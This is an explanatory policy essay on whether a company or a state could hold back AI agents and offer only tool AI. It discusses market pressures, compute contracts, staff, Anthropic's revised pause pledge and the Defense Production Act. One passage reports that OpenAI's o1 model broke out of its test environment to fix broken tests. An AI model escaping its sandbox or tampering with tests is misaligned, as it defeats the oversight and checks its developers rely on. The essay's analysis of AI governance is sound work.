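# Whether a government or a private company could hold back AI agents for longer

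## What a tool-only policy is and who could hold one

Under a tool-only policy, an AI developer chooses to offer and use only AI that answers questions and gives advice. It holds back AI agents, which act on their own, even though it could build them. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, put forward the underlying idea in 2011, suggesting that a very capable AI could run in a "tool mode", working out what to do and leaving people to do it. The main attraction is safety, because an agent's mistake may do harm before anybody notices it, whereas a bad answer does little harm until somebody acts on it. It is much less clear whether a developer could keep to such a rule for years while customers and officials asked for more. That may depend on whether the developer is a company or a state.

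### Tools, agents and the cases in between

Suppose someone has to fly to a meeting in another city. A tool can list flights with prices, but the traveller has to pick one and book it. An agent can pick and book the flight for them, and if the airline cancels it overnight, the agent may have found another one by morning.

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. In a passage that Gwern Branwen quotes in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Karnofsky reduced tools and agents to two lines of instructions each. The first line, which is the same for both, calculates which action would do best on some measure, given the data. In the second line, a tool explains the result to the user, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought this was good news, because programmers who can separate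 the two lines can always choose the tool version. But it also means that anyone who has a strong tool can turn it into an agent by changing one line.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who wants governments to prevent smarter-than-human autonomous AI, draws the boundary differently. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the overlap of three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of tasks) and intelligence (competence at those tasks). Tool AI is, roughly, any AI that stays outside that overlap and under human control. The chapter *Engineering the future* gives some of the least worrying examples. An auction bidding bot acts by itself but can do little besides bid, a small language model is general but neither autonomous nor very able, and the Go program AlphaGo is superhuman at one board game. So some systems that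 act alone are tools on Aguirre's account, and the essay's table of terms includes "competent but narrow and controllable agents" among its examples of Tool AI.

Aguirre adds the condition that, to the degree that a system acts by itself, a guarantee must limit its scope. By a guarantee, he means a probability that something will happen and a reason to believe that number. Engineers can already prove simple properties of quite short programs in this way, but doing so for a large AI model is still a goal.

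This definition works better for deciding which AI is dangerous than for deciding who can hold back, because a leader under pressure could keep declaring its newest agent narrow enough, or controllable enough, to pass as a tool. A simpler distinction is easier to check, so from here on *tool AI* means AI that answers, predicts or designs on request, while a person decides on and carries out each action. An *agent* is a general-purpose AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts without approval of each step. The bidding bot, AlphaGo and airliner autopilots fit neither term, since they act on their own but are not general-purpose, and a tool-only policy doesn't affect them. A general-purpose model that spends three hours on a bug report, running commands as it goes, is an agent, even if its owner only uses it for programming.

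The blunter line also has a weakness, because some assistants propose an action and wait for the user to approve it with a click. A user who reads each proposal is still deciding, but it is hard to say what a user who clicks "accept" two hundred times in an afternoon has decided. Branwen expects users to check less in this way as they come to trust a tool. A leader that wanted to evade its own rule without announcing it would probably start with these approvals.

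### What the leader gives up

The policy matters most when the *leader* holds it. The leader is the developer, public or private, whose AI is clearly ahead of all others, and its *lead* is the time a rival would need to reach the leader's current capability. If a developer in the middle of the field renounces agents, its customers will go elsewhere and not much will change.

Restraint can apply at three levels: selling agents to the public, the government's use of them, and their use by the leader's own researchers. A leader can hold back at one level but not another. For example, a state laboratory might sell nothing but still supply agents to the intelligence services, or a company might refuse government work but sell agents to everyone else.

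Research is the level that outsiders are least able to check. Anyone can see what a laboratory sells, but mostly only the laboratory knows what its staff run on their own machines. *When AI builds itself* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, includes a chart of model releases that marks internal access to Claude Mythos Preview separately from its release. Anthropic had no tool-only policy and was selling earlier agents at the time. Still, a gap between having a model and releasing it is normal in the business, and a leader could lengthen that gap without outsiders noticing.

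The same report gives some idea of how much restraint would slow research. The amount of code each Anthropic engineer added per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of only suggesting it for an engineer to copy and paste. That change is close to a switch from tool to agent inside one company. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the real gain, since it measures the number of lines and not their quality. The models also got better over the same period, so the switch to agents doesn't explain the whole rise. But a leader whose researchers went back to copying and pasting would very likely slow down while its rivals would not.

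Suppose a leader is *L* months ahead but, because it doesn't use agents in research, advances at only a fraction *s* of its rival's speed. The rival closes 1 − *s* months of the gap every month and catches up after *L*/(1 − *s*) months. If the lead is twelve months, the rival catches up in sixteen months when the leader moves at a quarter of its speed, two years at half, and ten years at nine tenths. This assumes that both speeds stay constant and that the rival learns nothing from the leader's published work, so the real times could be shorter. A leader that wants to keep withholding agents from everyone else therefore has a good reason to use them in its own laboratory, to protect its lead.

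### Why tools tend to become agents

Branwen's essay is the usual source for the argument that tool AI is unstable, although Branwen describes the economic half of it as the reason people most commonly point out. Agents finish the work, which is what people want, while tools only help them do it. Waiting for a person also limits speed. If human approval takes up half the time of each decision in a trading system, making everything else instantaneous will only double the pace, and as the AI improves, the human accounts for more of the remaining delay. People may also stop adding much to quality. In "advanced chess", where human players use chess programs during the game, the humans at first contributed a great deal by choosing among the programs' suggestions. By Branwen's account, from around 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as a misclick.

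The other half of the argument is that acting can make a system more capable. A system that chooses which data to look at, how long to compute and which experiment to try next will usually learn faster than one that can't make those choices. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, then improved from professional to superhuman strength through self-play. Branwen adds that an agent can always restrict itself to talking, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when action doesn't help. A short online post, *Tools want to become agents*, argues that if you ask a tool for the best plan your resources allow, the AI is one of those resources, perhaps the most effective one, so the best plan may be to let it act.

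The point about capability is a weaker objection to a tool-only policy than it might seem. A developer can train a model by trial and error in a simulated environment, as AlphaGo was trained on a Go board, and still sell it purely as an adviser. Language models also get much of their ability from predicting fixed text. Such trial-and-error training may still affect how the model behaves. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective, whether or not anyone intends it. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. That is a reason to watch what a supposed tool does, but it doesn't show that a developer must put agents on the market.

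The economic argument is harder to answer. Branwen concedes that regulation or fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but insists that the economic pressure to adopt them never goes away. If regulation can hold off that pressure, it matters a good deal who regulates and what they want for themselves.

### Starting from December 2026

Agents are ordinary products in December 2026, whereas Karnofsky could treat the tool as the normal form of software and the agent as a special mode. JetBrains, which sells coding agents, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers for *AI Coding Agents* (2026). It found that 90 percent used such agents at work at least weekly between May and July, and 68 percent used them daily. Programmers adopted agents earlier than most people, so other occupations will be well behind, but they are catching up. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming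 a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported that Codex, the company's agent, had more than 5 million weekly users in June. About a fifth were knowledge workers outside software development, and their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers.

The change has gone further inside the leading companies. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied usage data from OpenAI in *The Shift to Agentic AI* and found that Codex had largely replaced ChatGPT, the company's chatbot, for work there. OpenAI said that 98 percent of its employees used Codex (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*). At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April that AI generated 75 percent of the company's new code, up from 25 percent in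 2024, and described engineers as supervising autonomous digital teams (Semafor, 2026, *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated*). The work also goes beyond writing code. By September, Anthropic was saying that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

A leader that adopted a tool-only policy today could withdraw the agents that customers already use, which would break many working arrangements at once. Or it could leave those agents in place and offer its newer models only as tools. The second option is weaker than the strict policy and easier to start, but it gets harder to maintain. Anthropic reports that the length of the tasks AI models can reliably complete has been doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, a one-year freeze would leave the leader's customers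 with agents that manage tasks an eighth as long as the newest ones elsewhere.

Either version also has to cover agents that customers build themselves. Aguirre notes that a language model needs only a wrapper to become an agent. A wrapper is ordinary software that carries out the model's instructions and feeds it the results. A leader that sells open-ended access to its best model is therefore selling the main component of an agent, whatever it calls the product. It would need to limit how customers use the model and find a way to detect violations.

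### From private company to government project

The organizations that could hold such a policy can be ordered by ownership. At one end is the ordinary private company, whose directors answer to its shareholders. Next is the public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that directors must weigh against shareholders' financial interest. This legal form gives directors some protection if they turn down revenue, but doesn't require them to do so. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that in June 2026 the company was urging an industrywide pause in AI development while preparing to go public with a valuation of almost $1 trillion. Urging an industrywide pause commits Anthropic to much less than pausing alone would.

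Under *soft nationalization*, the state has more control over a company, through rules, contracts and pressure, but doesn't own it. Officials might license its models, place inspectors in its offices or approve its customers. The company must satisfy both shareholders and officials, and the officials won't necessarily be more cautious. The state has the most control over a *government-run project*, which it owns, funds and directs. The usual example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. No such project currently leads in AI.

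Who can end the policy depends on where its holder falls on the scale from private company to government. A chief executive, a board or impatient investors can end it at a company, while in a government a president or minister can, possibly one who recently took office and never agreed to it.

A leading project run by a government might hold back its agents for longer than a company would, because it doesn't depend on sales and because a state, unlike a company, can forbid people within its borders to build their own agents or buy them elsewhere. But a state also answers to soldiers and politicians, who have their own uses for systems that act. Branwen's essay names free markets and military use as two settings in which competition penalizes a lack of agency.

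## Market pressure on a private leader, and how much of it a state escapes

A company that withholds agents comes under pressure from four groups. Customers pay more for finished work than for advice, and rivals that sell agents take those customers. Investors have put money into computers and expect revenue from them, and staff can leave for an employer with bigger plans. A long lead eases the pressure from rivals a good deal but does little about the other three groups. A government-run project escapes part of this pressure, though finance officials will still want to know what it earns.

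### What customers pay for

Suppose a task takes an office worker four hours and the worker's time costs $60 an hour. A tool that halves the time saves $120. An agent does the whole task, but the worker spends half an hour checking the result and has to do the task from scratch if it's wrong. If the agent succeeds 95 percent of the time, the worker spends 0.7 hours on average (half an hour of checking, plus a 5 percent chance of four hours' work), and the customer saves $198. This estimate favors the agent because it assumes the check catches every failure. But it leaves out the agent's bigger advantage, which is that one person can start ten agents and leave them running, while a tool works only when somebody is using it.

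The best figures on what this is worth come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October ahead of its planned sale of shares. The filing divides revenue by how customers pay, so it does not give the exact share that comes from agents. According to 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, customers who pay by usage brought in $13.1 billion in the first half of 2026, about 80 percent of the total, and subscriptions brought in $3.2 billion. Much of the usage revenue probably comes from agents, since a program that writes, tests and repairs code for hours uses far more computing than a chat. But usage revenue also includes ordinary chatbots that businesses build on Claude, and some subscribers use agents, so the 80 percent is only a rough guide to the share from agents.

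According to the filing, people on the Claude Enterprise plan who didn't use Claude Code, the company's programming agent, spent less than $75 a month on average in the third quarter. The top 5 percent of those who did use it spent about 20 times as much, or up to $1,500 a month. The typical difference must be smaller, because this compares the heaviest users in one group with the average of the other.

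Claude Code's sales give a lower bound on Anthropic's revenue from agents, because they exclude agents that customers build on Claude. *SOTA model nightclub hype cycle* (2026), from Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, puts those sales at $2.5 billion in February 2026, twice the figure at the end of 2025. This is a run rate, or recent sales scaled up to a full year. It was a little under a fifth of Anthropic's total run rate that month, which was about $14 billion. Sacra's figure for OpenAI's Codex was $1 billion in January, about a twentieth of that company's total.

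Both companies have grown a lot since then. OpenAI's annualized revenue had passed $40 billion by August, amid strong demand for Codex and a second agent, ChatGPT Work, according to La República's *Ingresos anualizados de OpenAI superan los US$40.000 millones antes de OPI* (2026). Anthropic's had reached about $81 billion by the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Agents' share of revenue has very likely risen at both companies, but neither figure shows by how much.

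Agents are also becoming harder to separate from these companies' other products. The prospectus sorts AI products into three generations: chatbots, assistants inside a single application, and "virtual collaborators" that take on a goal and work on it for a long time. In September 2026 Anthropic began to merge its chat application with Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, so that a user can go from a simple question to a long task in the same conversation (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). A leader that wanted to sell only tools would have to separate the two again.

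### What a lead does against rivals

If the leader sells only tools, its customers will compare its tool with a rival's agent. In the example above, the tool leaves the customer two hours of work per task. The rival's agent leaves half an hour of checking, plus four hours whenever it fails. At the same price, the agent is the better choice if it succeeds more than 62.5 percent of the time, so customers would choose it even if it failed on a third of its tasks.

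A lead raises the success rate that a rival's agent needs in this calculation. If the leader's tool lets the worker finish in one hour, the rival's agent has to succeed 87.5 percent of the time. A longer lead raises that rate further, and a long enough one would keep rivals' agents below it for most kinds of work. A leader starting in December 2026 would have less of this protection, because agents from several companies are already good enough that most professional programmers use them every week. To get those programmers to go back to tools, the leader would have to offer tools much better than anything they had used before.

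Little stops Anthropic's customers from switching to a competitor. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, noted that many of them pay by usage and make no commitment beyond the current year. Its five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Nearly half of first-half revenue came through the online marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which both invest in Anthropic and compete with it. A customer who already buys Claude there could easily find a substitute.

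There are some signs that customers switch between OpenAI and Anthropic, although both sell agents and the evidence comes partly from people with a stake in the matter. In July, OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, told employees that people who had relied heavily on Claude Code were getting very high bills and looking for an alternative, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic later said that its Opus 5.5 model cut customers' cost per task by about 40 percent. Its revenue grew 45 percent to $16.8 billion in the third quarter. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) called this disappointing and blamed a temporary decline in the practical quality of Anthropic's models relative to OpenAI's. OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50 percent to $10 billion in the same quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. But EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s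 Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reported that its annualized revenue was the same at the end of November as two months earlier, and that the quarter was running nearly 20 percent below internal projections. If growth can change this quickly between two companies that both sell agents, a company that sold none could presumably lose its customers within a few quarters.

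Selling tools may also shorten the lead, because a leader that sold only tools would still be selling answers that rivals could use to train their own models. Fried reported that 5 to 7 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its rules. Some outside experts believe that much of this was distillation, in which a developer puts an enormous number of questions to a model and trains its own model on the answers.

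As a company's lead grows, it is less likely to lose customers by holding back an agent, but it gives up more money by doing so. When several companies sell similar agents, competition pushes the price down, and a company that abstains gives up only its share of the market. A company two years ahead could charge nearly the full $198 for an agent that nobody else can offer.

### Investors and the computers they pay for

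AI companies order computing power years before they use it. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts the company's seven main contracts for computing capacity at $630 billion, of which 70 percent, or $441 billion, can't be canceled. Two weeks later an amended filing gave a broader total of $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of it for computing. Anthropic expects $451.6 billion of this to fall due by the end of 2030.

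Spread evenly over the fifty months from November 2026, that is about $9 billion a month, or $108 billion a year, compared with Anthropic's run rate of $81 billion. The company would need about 120 million office workers paying $75 a month to cover the computers alone. Agents solve this problem because they bring in more money and use the capacity that Anthropic has already agreed to buy. A tool-only policy would leave much of that capacity idle while the payments continued.

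Anthropic signed these contracts expecting to sell agents. A leader that intended to hold back could have ordered fewer computers or insisted on contracts it could leave. Anthropic's deal with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, allows either side to cancel with 90 days' notice. By Mowshowitz's figures, the company also had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in the summer, which would cover the average payment for a little over fourteen months without any revenue. Its operations generated $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of the year. A company in this position can afford to hold back for a few months, but several years would be much harder to afford.

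Anthropic's shareholders couldn't easily dismiss leaders who chose to hold back agents. Under the structure in its prospectus, the seven founders hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust chooses a majority of the board. The pressure would come earlier, when the company next needed money. In February 2026 Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, and Philippe Laffont, whose firm Coatue took part, credited its rapid growth to its focus on programming agents and business customers. Investors who buy shares for that reason would offer the company much less if it gave up agents.

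A lead over rivals doesn't remove this pressure. It might make investors more patient for a while, since they would have no better company to move their money to, but the company would still have to pay what it had committed to spend on data centres, however far ahead it was.

### Staff who could work elsewhere

Employees have two reasons to dislike a tool-only policy. Researchers who want to build the most capable systems will find the work less interesting, and many of them own shares whose value depends on growth. They are also hard to replace. Anthropic had only about 5,300 employees at the end of September, and its revenue over the previous twelve months was more than $6.6 million per employee. In 2025 Meta was offering some researchers at rival companies more than $100 million to move, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

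In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft. The board had full legal authority to dismiss him, but he was back within five days. The dispute wasn't about agents, and many employees objected to how the board had acted, so it doesn't directly test whether staff would revolt against caution. But a board that expects most of the company to leave will find it very hard to hold to any policy.

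People also leave AI companies because they want more caution. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in large part over how it handled safety. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024, complained that safety had taken a back seat to products, and joined Anthropic. A cautious leader would attract some recruits like these, and its remaining staff might support the policy more firmly as those who disliked it left. It is hard to guess how many of the best engineers would join or stay. A lead helps a little with recruiting and keeping staff, because ambitious people like to work on the most advanced models, but each person who leaves takes knowledge to a rival and shortens the lead.

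### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic has already tried to hold back under this kind of pressure. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, the company committed to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind the models' abilities. In February 2026 it published a new version that no longer promised to pause alone. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Perrigo 2026, *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*). Anthropic argues in the policy that if only careful developers pause, careless ones will set the pace and the careful ones will lose the chance to do safety research on the strongest models.

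Kaplan denied that the company was giving in to the market. One critic in the same article was Chris Painter, policy director of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He thought the change showed that methods for assessing and reducing risk were failing to keep up with the models. He also worried that, without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

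Anthropic's stated reason is difficult to separate from the commercial one, since both depend on what rivals do. A company that sincerely believed a lone pause was useless would write much the same policy as one that merely wanted to keep its customers, but only the sincere company would be likely to pause if it were far enough ahead. Anthropic promises something similar in the new version, where it says it will delay development if it believes that it leads the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

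That condition nearly describes a leader with a clear lead, so the February decision doesn't prove that such a leader couldn't hold back. But Anthropic decides for itself whether the condition holds, and it would be deciding while facing the computing bills described above. It also does not appear to be preparing to withhold agents from its own laboratory. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic is willing to slow down only as part of an industrywide effort, and its central business plan is to have AI automate AI research. In the filing, Anthropic warns that it will fall behind its rivals if this plan fails.

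### When companies have held something back

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in widely used software. Anthropic gave access to about a dozen named partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about forty other organizations that maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers found them. At the time the company was preparing to sell shares and had strong reason to show its best model to as many customers as possible.

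The decision shows that a company can turn down sales of its most capable model over a specific danger. It's weaker evidence for a tool-only policy, because the partners used the model as an agent to search code for flaws. Anthropic limited who could have the agent but still let it act, and its other agents stayed on sale. Anthropic also probably gave up less than it seems, because, according to the prospectus, it has been short of computing power and can't meet demand. A company that can't serve all its customers loses less by keeping an expensive model from most of them. By October, the filing listed Mythos with Opus, Sonnet and Haiku as one of the four model families under Anthropic's products. In another case, Anthropic refused a government demand to allow its models to be used for any lawful purpose. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the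 company told investors it could lose customers over the dispute.

AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system as a private monopoly, held back a technology for much longer. Mark Clark, a historian of technology, describes the case in *Suppressing Innovation* (1993), an article on magnetic recording at Bell Laboratories, the company's research arm. By 1934 Clarence Hickman, an engineer there, had built a working answering machine that recorded callers' messages. AT&T's management didn't want subscribers to have it. They feared that people would make fewer calls if the other side could record them, because businesspeople would stop making deals by telephone and callers would avoid private subjects.

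AT&T, a private monopoly, kept recorders off its telephone lines for more than a decade. A government regulator ended that restraint in 1947, when the Federal Communications Commission ruled against the company's ban and allowed customers to use recording devices if a regular beep warned the other party. AT&T's restraint also didn't stop other companies from developing the technology. The German company AEG showed its Magnetophon tape recorder in Berlin in 1935, and American firms built on that machine after the war.

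The AT&T case shows that a private company can hold back an invention, but whether it supports a tool-only policy depends on why AT&T did it. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from a new product than a newcomer does, because the new product replaces profits the monopolist already has. If the old product earns *A* and the new one would earn *B*, a newcomer gains *B* but the monopolist gains only *B* − *A*. AT&T's managers believed that recording would reduce the value of their main business, so by their estimate *B* − *A* was negative and holding back was the profitable choice.

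If Anthropic's heaviest agent users are any indication, agents would bring an AI leader far more revenue than it would lose from the tool subscriptions they replaced. AT&T shows that a monopoly can hold back a product that threatens its revenue. The board of a tool-only leader would be harder to persuade, because it would have to hold back a product that multiplies revenue, out of concern for people who mostly aren't its customers.

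The danger of agents could make restraint profitable if the leader expected to pay for the damage. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its systems might take harmful actions on their own, and that the insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe. But a company can lose no more than it owns. If a disaster bankrupted it, other people would bear the rest of the cost, so its shareholders have little financial reason to take that part into account.

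### What changes when the money is public

Even without investors or domestic competitors, a government-run project still faces foreign rivals and people who want finished work. It may well find it harder than a company to keep staff. The ordinary pay scale for American federal employees ends at around $200,000 a year, although contractors run most of the national laboratories and can pay more. A ban on building agents and a fraction of the usual salary would each give researchers a reason to go abroad.

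A state would also face pressure to justify its spending. Computing at the rate of Anthropic's commitments would cost it $108 billion a year, more than four times NASA's budget. Few finance ministries would pay that for long without asking the project to earn some of it back, and selling agents would be the obvious way. Legislators may not insist on revenue, but they want results to show voters. In 1993 Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a huge particle accelerator under construction in Texas, after spending about $2 billion on it, even though it had no competitor in the market. A tool-only project could at least point to new medicines or materials, though critics would ask how much more it could have done with agents.

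States have sold products they considered harmful, and the results depended heavily on what they were trying to achieve. To limit drinking, Sweden, Norway, Finland and Iceland give state-owned shops a monopoly on selling most strong alcoholic drinks for home consumption. The shops keep short hours, and Sweden forbids its chain, Systembolaget, from trying to maximize its profit. In 2000, Systembolaget tried opening on Saturdays in some counties, which a profit-seeking chain would have done long before. Sales there rose by nearly 4 percent compared with the rest of the country, as Norström and Skog (2005) found in *Saturday opening of alcohol retail shops in Sweden*.

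Larger changes have had larger effects. In 1969 Finland let grocery shops sell medium-strength beer, and alcohol consumption rose by 46 percent in a year, although the state monopoly also opened more of its shops at the same time. *Effects of Alcohol Retail Privatization on Excessive Alcohol Consumption* (Hahn, Middleton and colleagues, 2012) reviewed studies of places that had ended monopolies and found that sales of the privatized drinks typically rose by 44 percent. Some of the increase may have come from people who had previously bought elsewhere, but the state shops had clearly been selling less than private ones would have.

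American state lotteries, by contrast, advertise heavily and keep introducing new games, as a company would. New Hampshire started the first modern one in 1964 to raise money for schools, and most other states followed. *State Lotteries and Consumer Behavior* (Kearney, 2005) compared household spending before and after states introduced lotteries, using states without a new lottery as the baseline. It found that households cut their spending on things other than gambling by about $46 a month, or 2.4 percent, but didn't spend less on other kinds of gambling. The states had therefore created new gambling instead of replacing existing gambling, and poor households cut back on necessities to pay for it.

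State alcohol shops and state lotteries both face little or no legal competition. The Swedish government instructs its alcohol shops, Systembolaget, to limit harm rather than maximize sales, while American legislatures count on lottery money in their budgets. If a government told an AI project to hold back agents and funded it from general taxation, the project would look more like Systembolaget. If the project had to cover its computing costs with user fees, it would look more like a lottery, and its managers would soon have to justify to the treasury why they were withholding their best product. Even with tax funding, a legislature could loosen the restrictions, as Finland's did when it allowed beer in grocery shops.

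The comparison isn't perfect. Systembolaget sells the harmful product and only makes it less convenient to buy, whereas a tool-only project would refuse to sell agents at all. Alcohol also brings in tax revenue whichever shop sells it, so the Swedish treasury can worry less about the shops' profits, but a state would get no revenue from agents that nobody sells.

### Whether profit makes companies careless

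The argument so far depends on the assumption that a stronger interest in profit makes an organization less careful. American nuclear power offers an unusually good test of this. Until the late 1990s, almost all of the country's reactors belonged to utilities whose prices were set by state regulators. When a utility's costs rose, regulators usually let it charge customers more. Then many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold almost half of the 103 reactors to merchant companies, which sold power at market prices, kept their profits and bore their own losses. Some officials worried that the new owners would cut spending on safety.

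The economist Catherine Hausman examined this in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), using a method called difference in differences. It takes the change in a safety measure at the reactors that were sold and subtracts the change over the same years at the reactors that weren't, which removes improvements that all reactors shared. If forced shutdowns fell from two a year to one at the sold reactors and from two to one and a half at the others, the estimated effect of the sale would be half a shutdown fewer per year. The estimate would still be misleading if owners had sold the reactors that were about to become safer anyway, but states mostly changed their electricity markets because of high prices, not reactor safety.

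Hausman used several measures of safety, including fires, unplanned events that could lead to an accident, serious enforcement actions by the regulator and workers' radiation exposure. Safety didn't get worse after the sales, and on some measures it improved. The reactors also spent more time running. In *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012), Davis and Wolfram found that the change to competitive markets and larger owners was associated with a 10 percent increase in operating performance, mainly because reactors were out of service less often and for shorter periods.

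These results count against the simple claim that profit erodes caution. A merchant reactor earns money only while it runs, so its owner has good reason to prevent the small failures that shut it down. Similarly, an agent that deletes a customer's files is bad for an AI company's business, so a profit-seeking leader might put more effort than a ministry into making its agents reliable.

The incentives are different for a tool-only policy, however. At a reactor, care and revenue mostly go together, because maintenance keeps the plant running. A company that withholds agents gives up revenue every day, much as it would by leaving a finished reactor switched off to avoid an accident that may never happen. Hausman also could not measure the effect on very rare disasters, since none happened at these plants in the period. In addition, Hausman compared two kinds of company, most of them private,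 with the same federal regulator before and after the sale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at each plant and can order it to shut down. Merchant owners may have stayed careful partly because they had to, in which case the same profit motive could have quite different results at an AI company without such inspectors.

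## Whether a state can hold domestic users and its own agencies to tools

A company can withhold agents only from its own customers, while a state can withhold them from everyone inside its borders and use courts and police to enforce the decision. But users can build an agent at home from a good enough tool, and the state's own agencies would be among the most eager users.

### What each leader can forbid

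A company can ban agents in its terms of service, look for accounts that break the ban and close them, but a customer who loses an account can open one with a competitor the same day. Customers also dislike being monitored. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in 2026, it insisted on keeping customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get around the model's safeguards. The company conceded in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this hurt it with customers.

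A state can also forbid competitors' agents. It can require licenses for models, decide who gets advanced chips, and fine or imprison people who evade the rules. If that worked, the leader's tool would no longer compete with agents from other domestic companies, but it would still compete with agents from abroad and any that people built for themselves.

A state can do all of this without owning the leading developer, because a government that only regulates private developers has the same courts and customs officers. Ownership lets officials give that developer orders without first finding a law that allows them to, and it removes shareholders who might sue, but it gives officials no more power over anyone else.

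Beijing already holds a veto over which AI products citizens can use and what those products may say, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida. The institute offers this as a warning to Washington, but the description is fair for public services. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies whose generative AI could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules exempt organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. Beijing could use this veto to keep agents out of app stores, but it would need a separate rule to keep them out of a ministry or a state-owned bank.

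### What American law already allows

Congress has passed no law requiring a license to release an AI model, although several bills are pending. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues concluded in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024) that a thorough system for tracking and licensing the most advanced models would almost certainly need new legislation. Until Congress passes it, a president who wanted to hold private companies to tools would have to stretch older statutes.

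Officials most often mention the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed during the Korean War to let the president direct private industry for national defense. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, separates its powers. The president can put government orders at the front of a supplier's queue, which is routine and undisputed. He can also require a company to accept a contract, and allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Another part of the Act lets the government demand information, which the Biden administration used in 2023 to make AI companies report on their training runs and safety tests.

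Allocation is the power that might support a ban. Putting government orders first wouldn't stop anyone from selling agents, and demanding information would only help to find them. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that the government could compel the owners of computing power to serve its own project, leaving private developers too little to train advanced models. The effect would be close to nationalization, though no company would change hands. A government could perhaps go further and let companies keep their computers on condition that they don't run agents, but that is a much more adventurous reading of the statute.

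Hastings-Woodhouse notes that lawyers dispute whether any of this is feasible, particularly without approval from Congress or the courts. Presidents used the allocation power to ration metals such as copper and aluminum during the Korean War, but have barely used it since, except to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. The Supreme Court has also become skeptical of agencies that find vast powers in vague wording, and it used that reasoning to strike down most of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a report from CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, suggests keeping allocation for emergencies, and a tool-only policy that had to last ten years would be hard to justify as one.

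If the government took computing power by placing orders for it, it would also have to pay bills as large as Anthropic's. And the Act lapses unless Congress keeps renewing it. Phillips (2026) reported in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* that, as of September, the Act was due to expire in December and nobody had tested it on the most advanced models.

The government came close to testing it in February 2026, when Pentagon officials threatened to invoke the Act against Anthropic to make the company drop its limits on military use, according to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). The legal dispute depended on whether Claude without those limits was the same product on new terms or a product that Anthropic didn't sell. Regulations let companies refuse an order for something they don't supply, unless the Commerce Department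 directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thought that the broad allocation power somewhat favored the government, but that an order to retrain the model would be harder to defend and might violate the company's freedom of speech.

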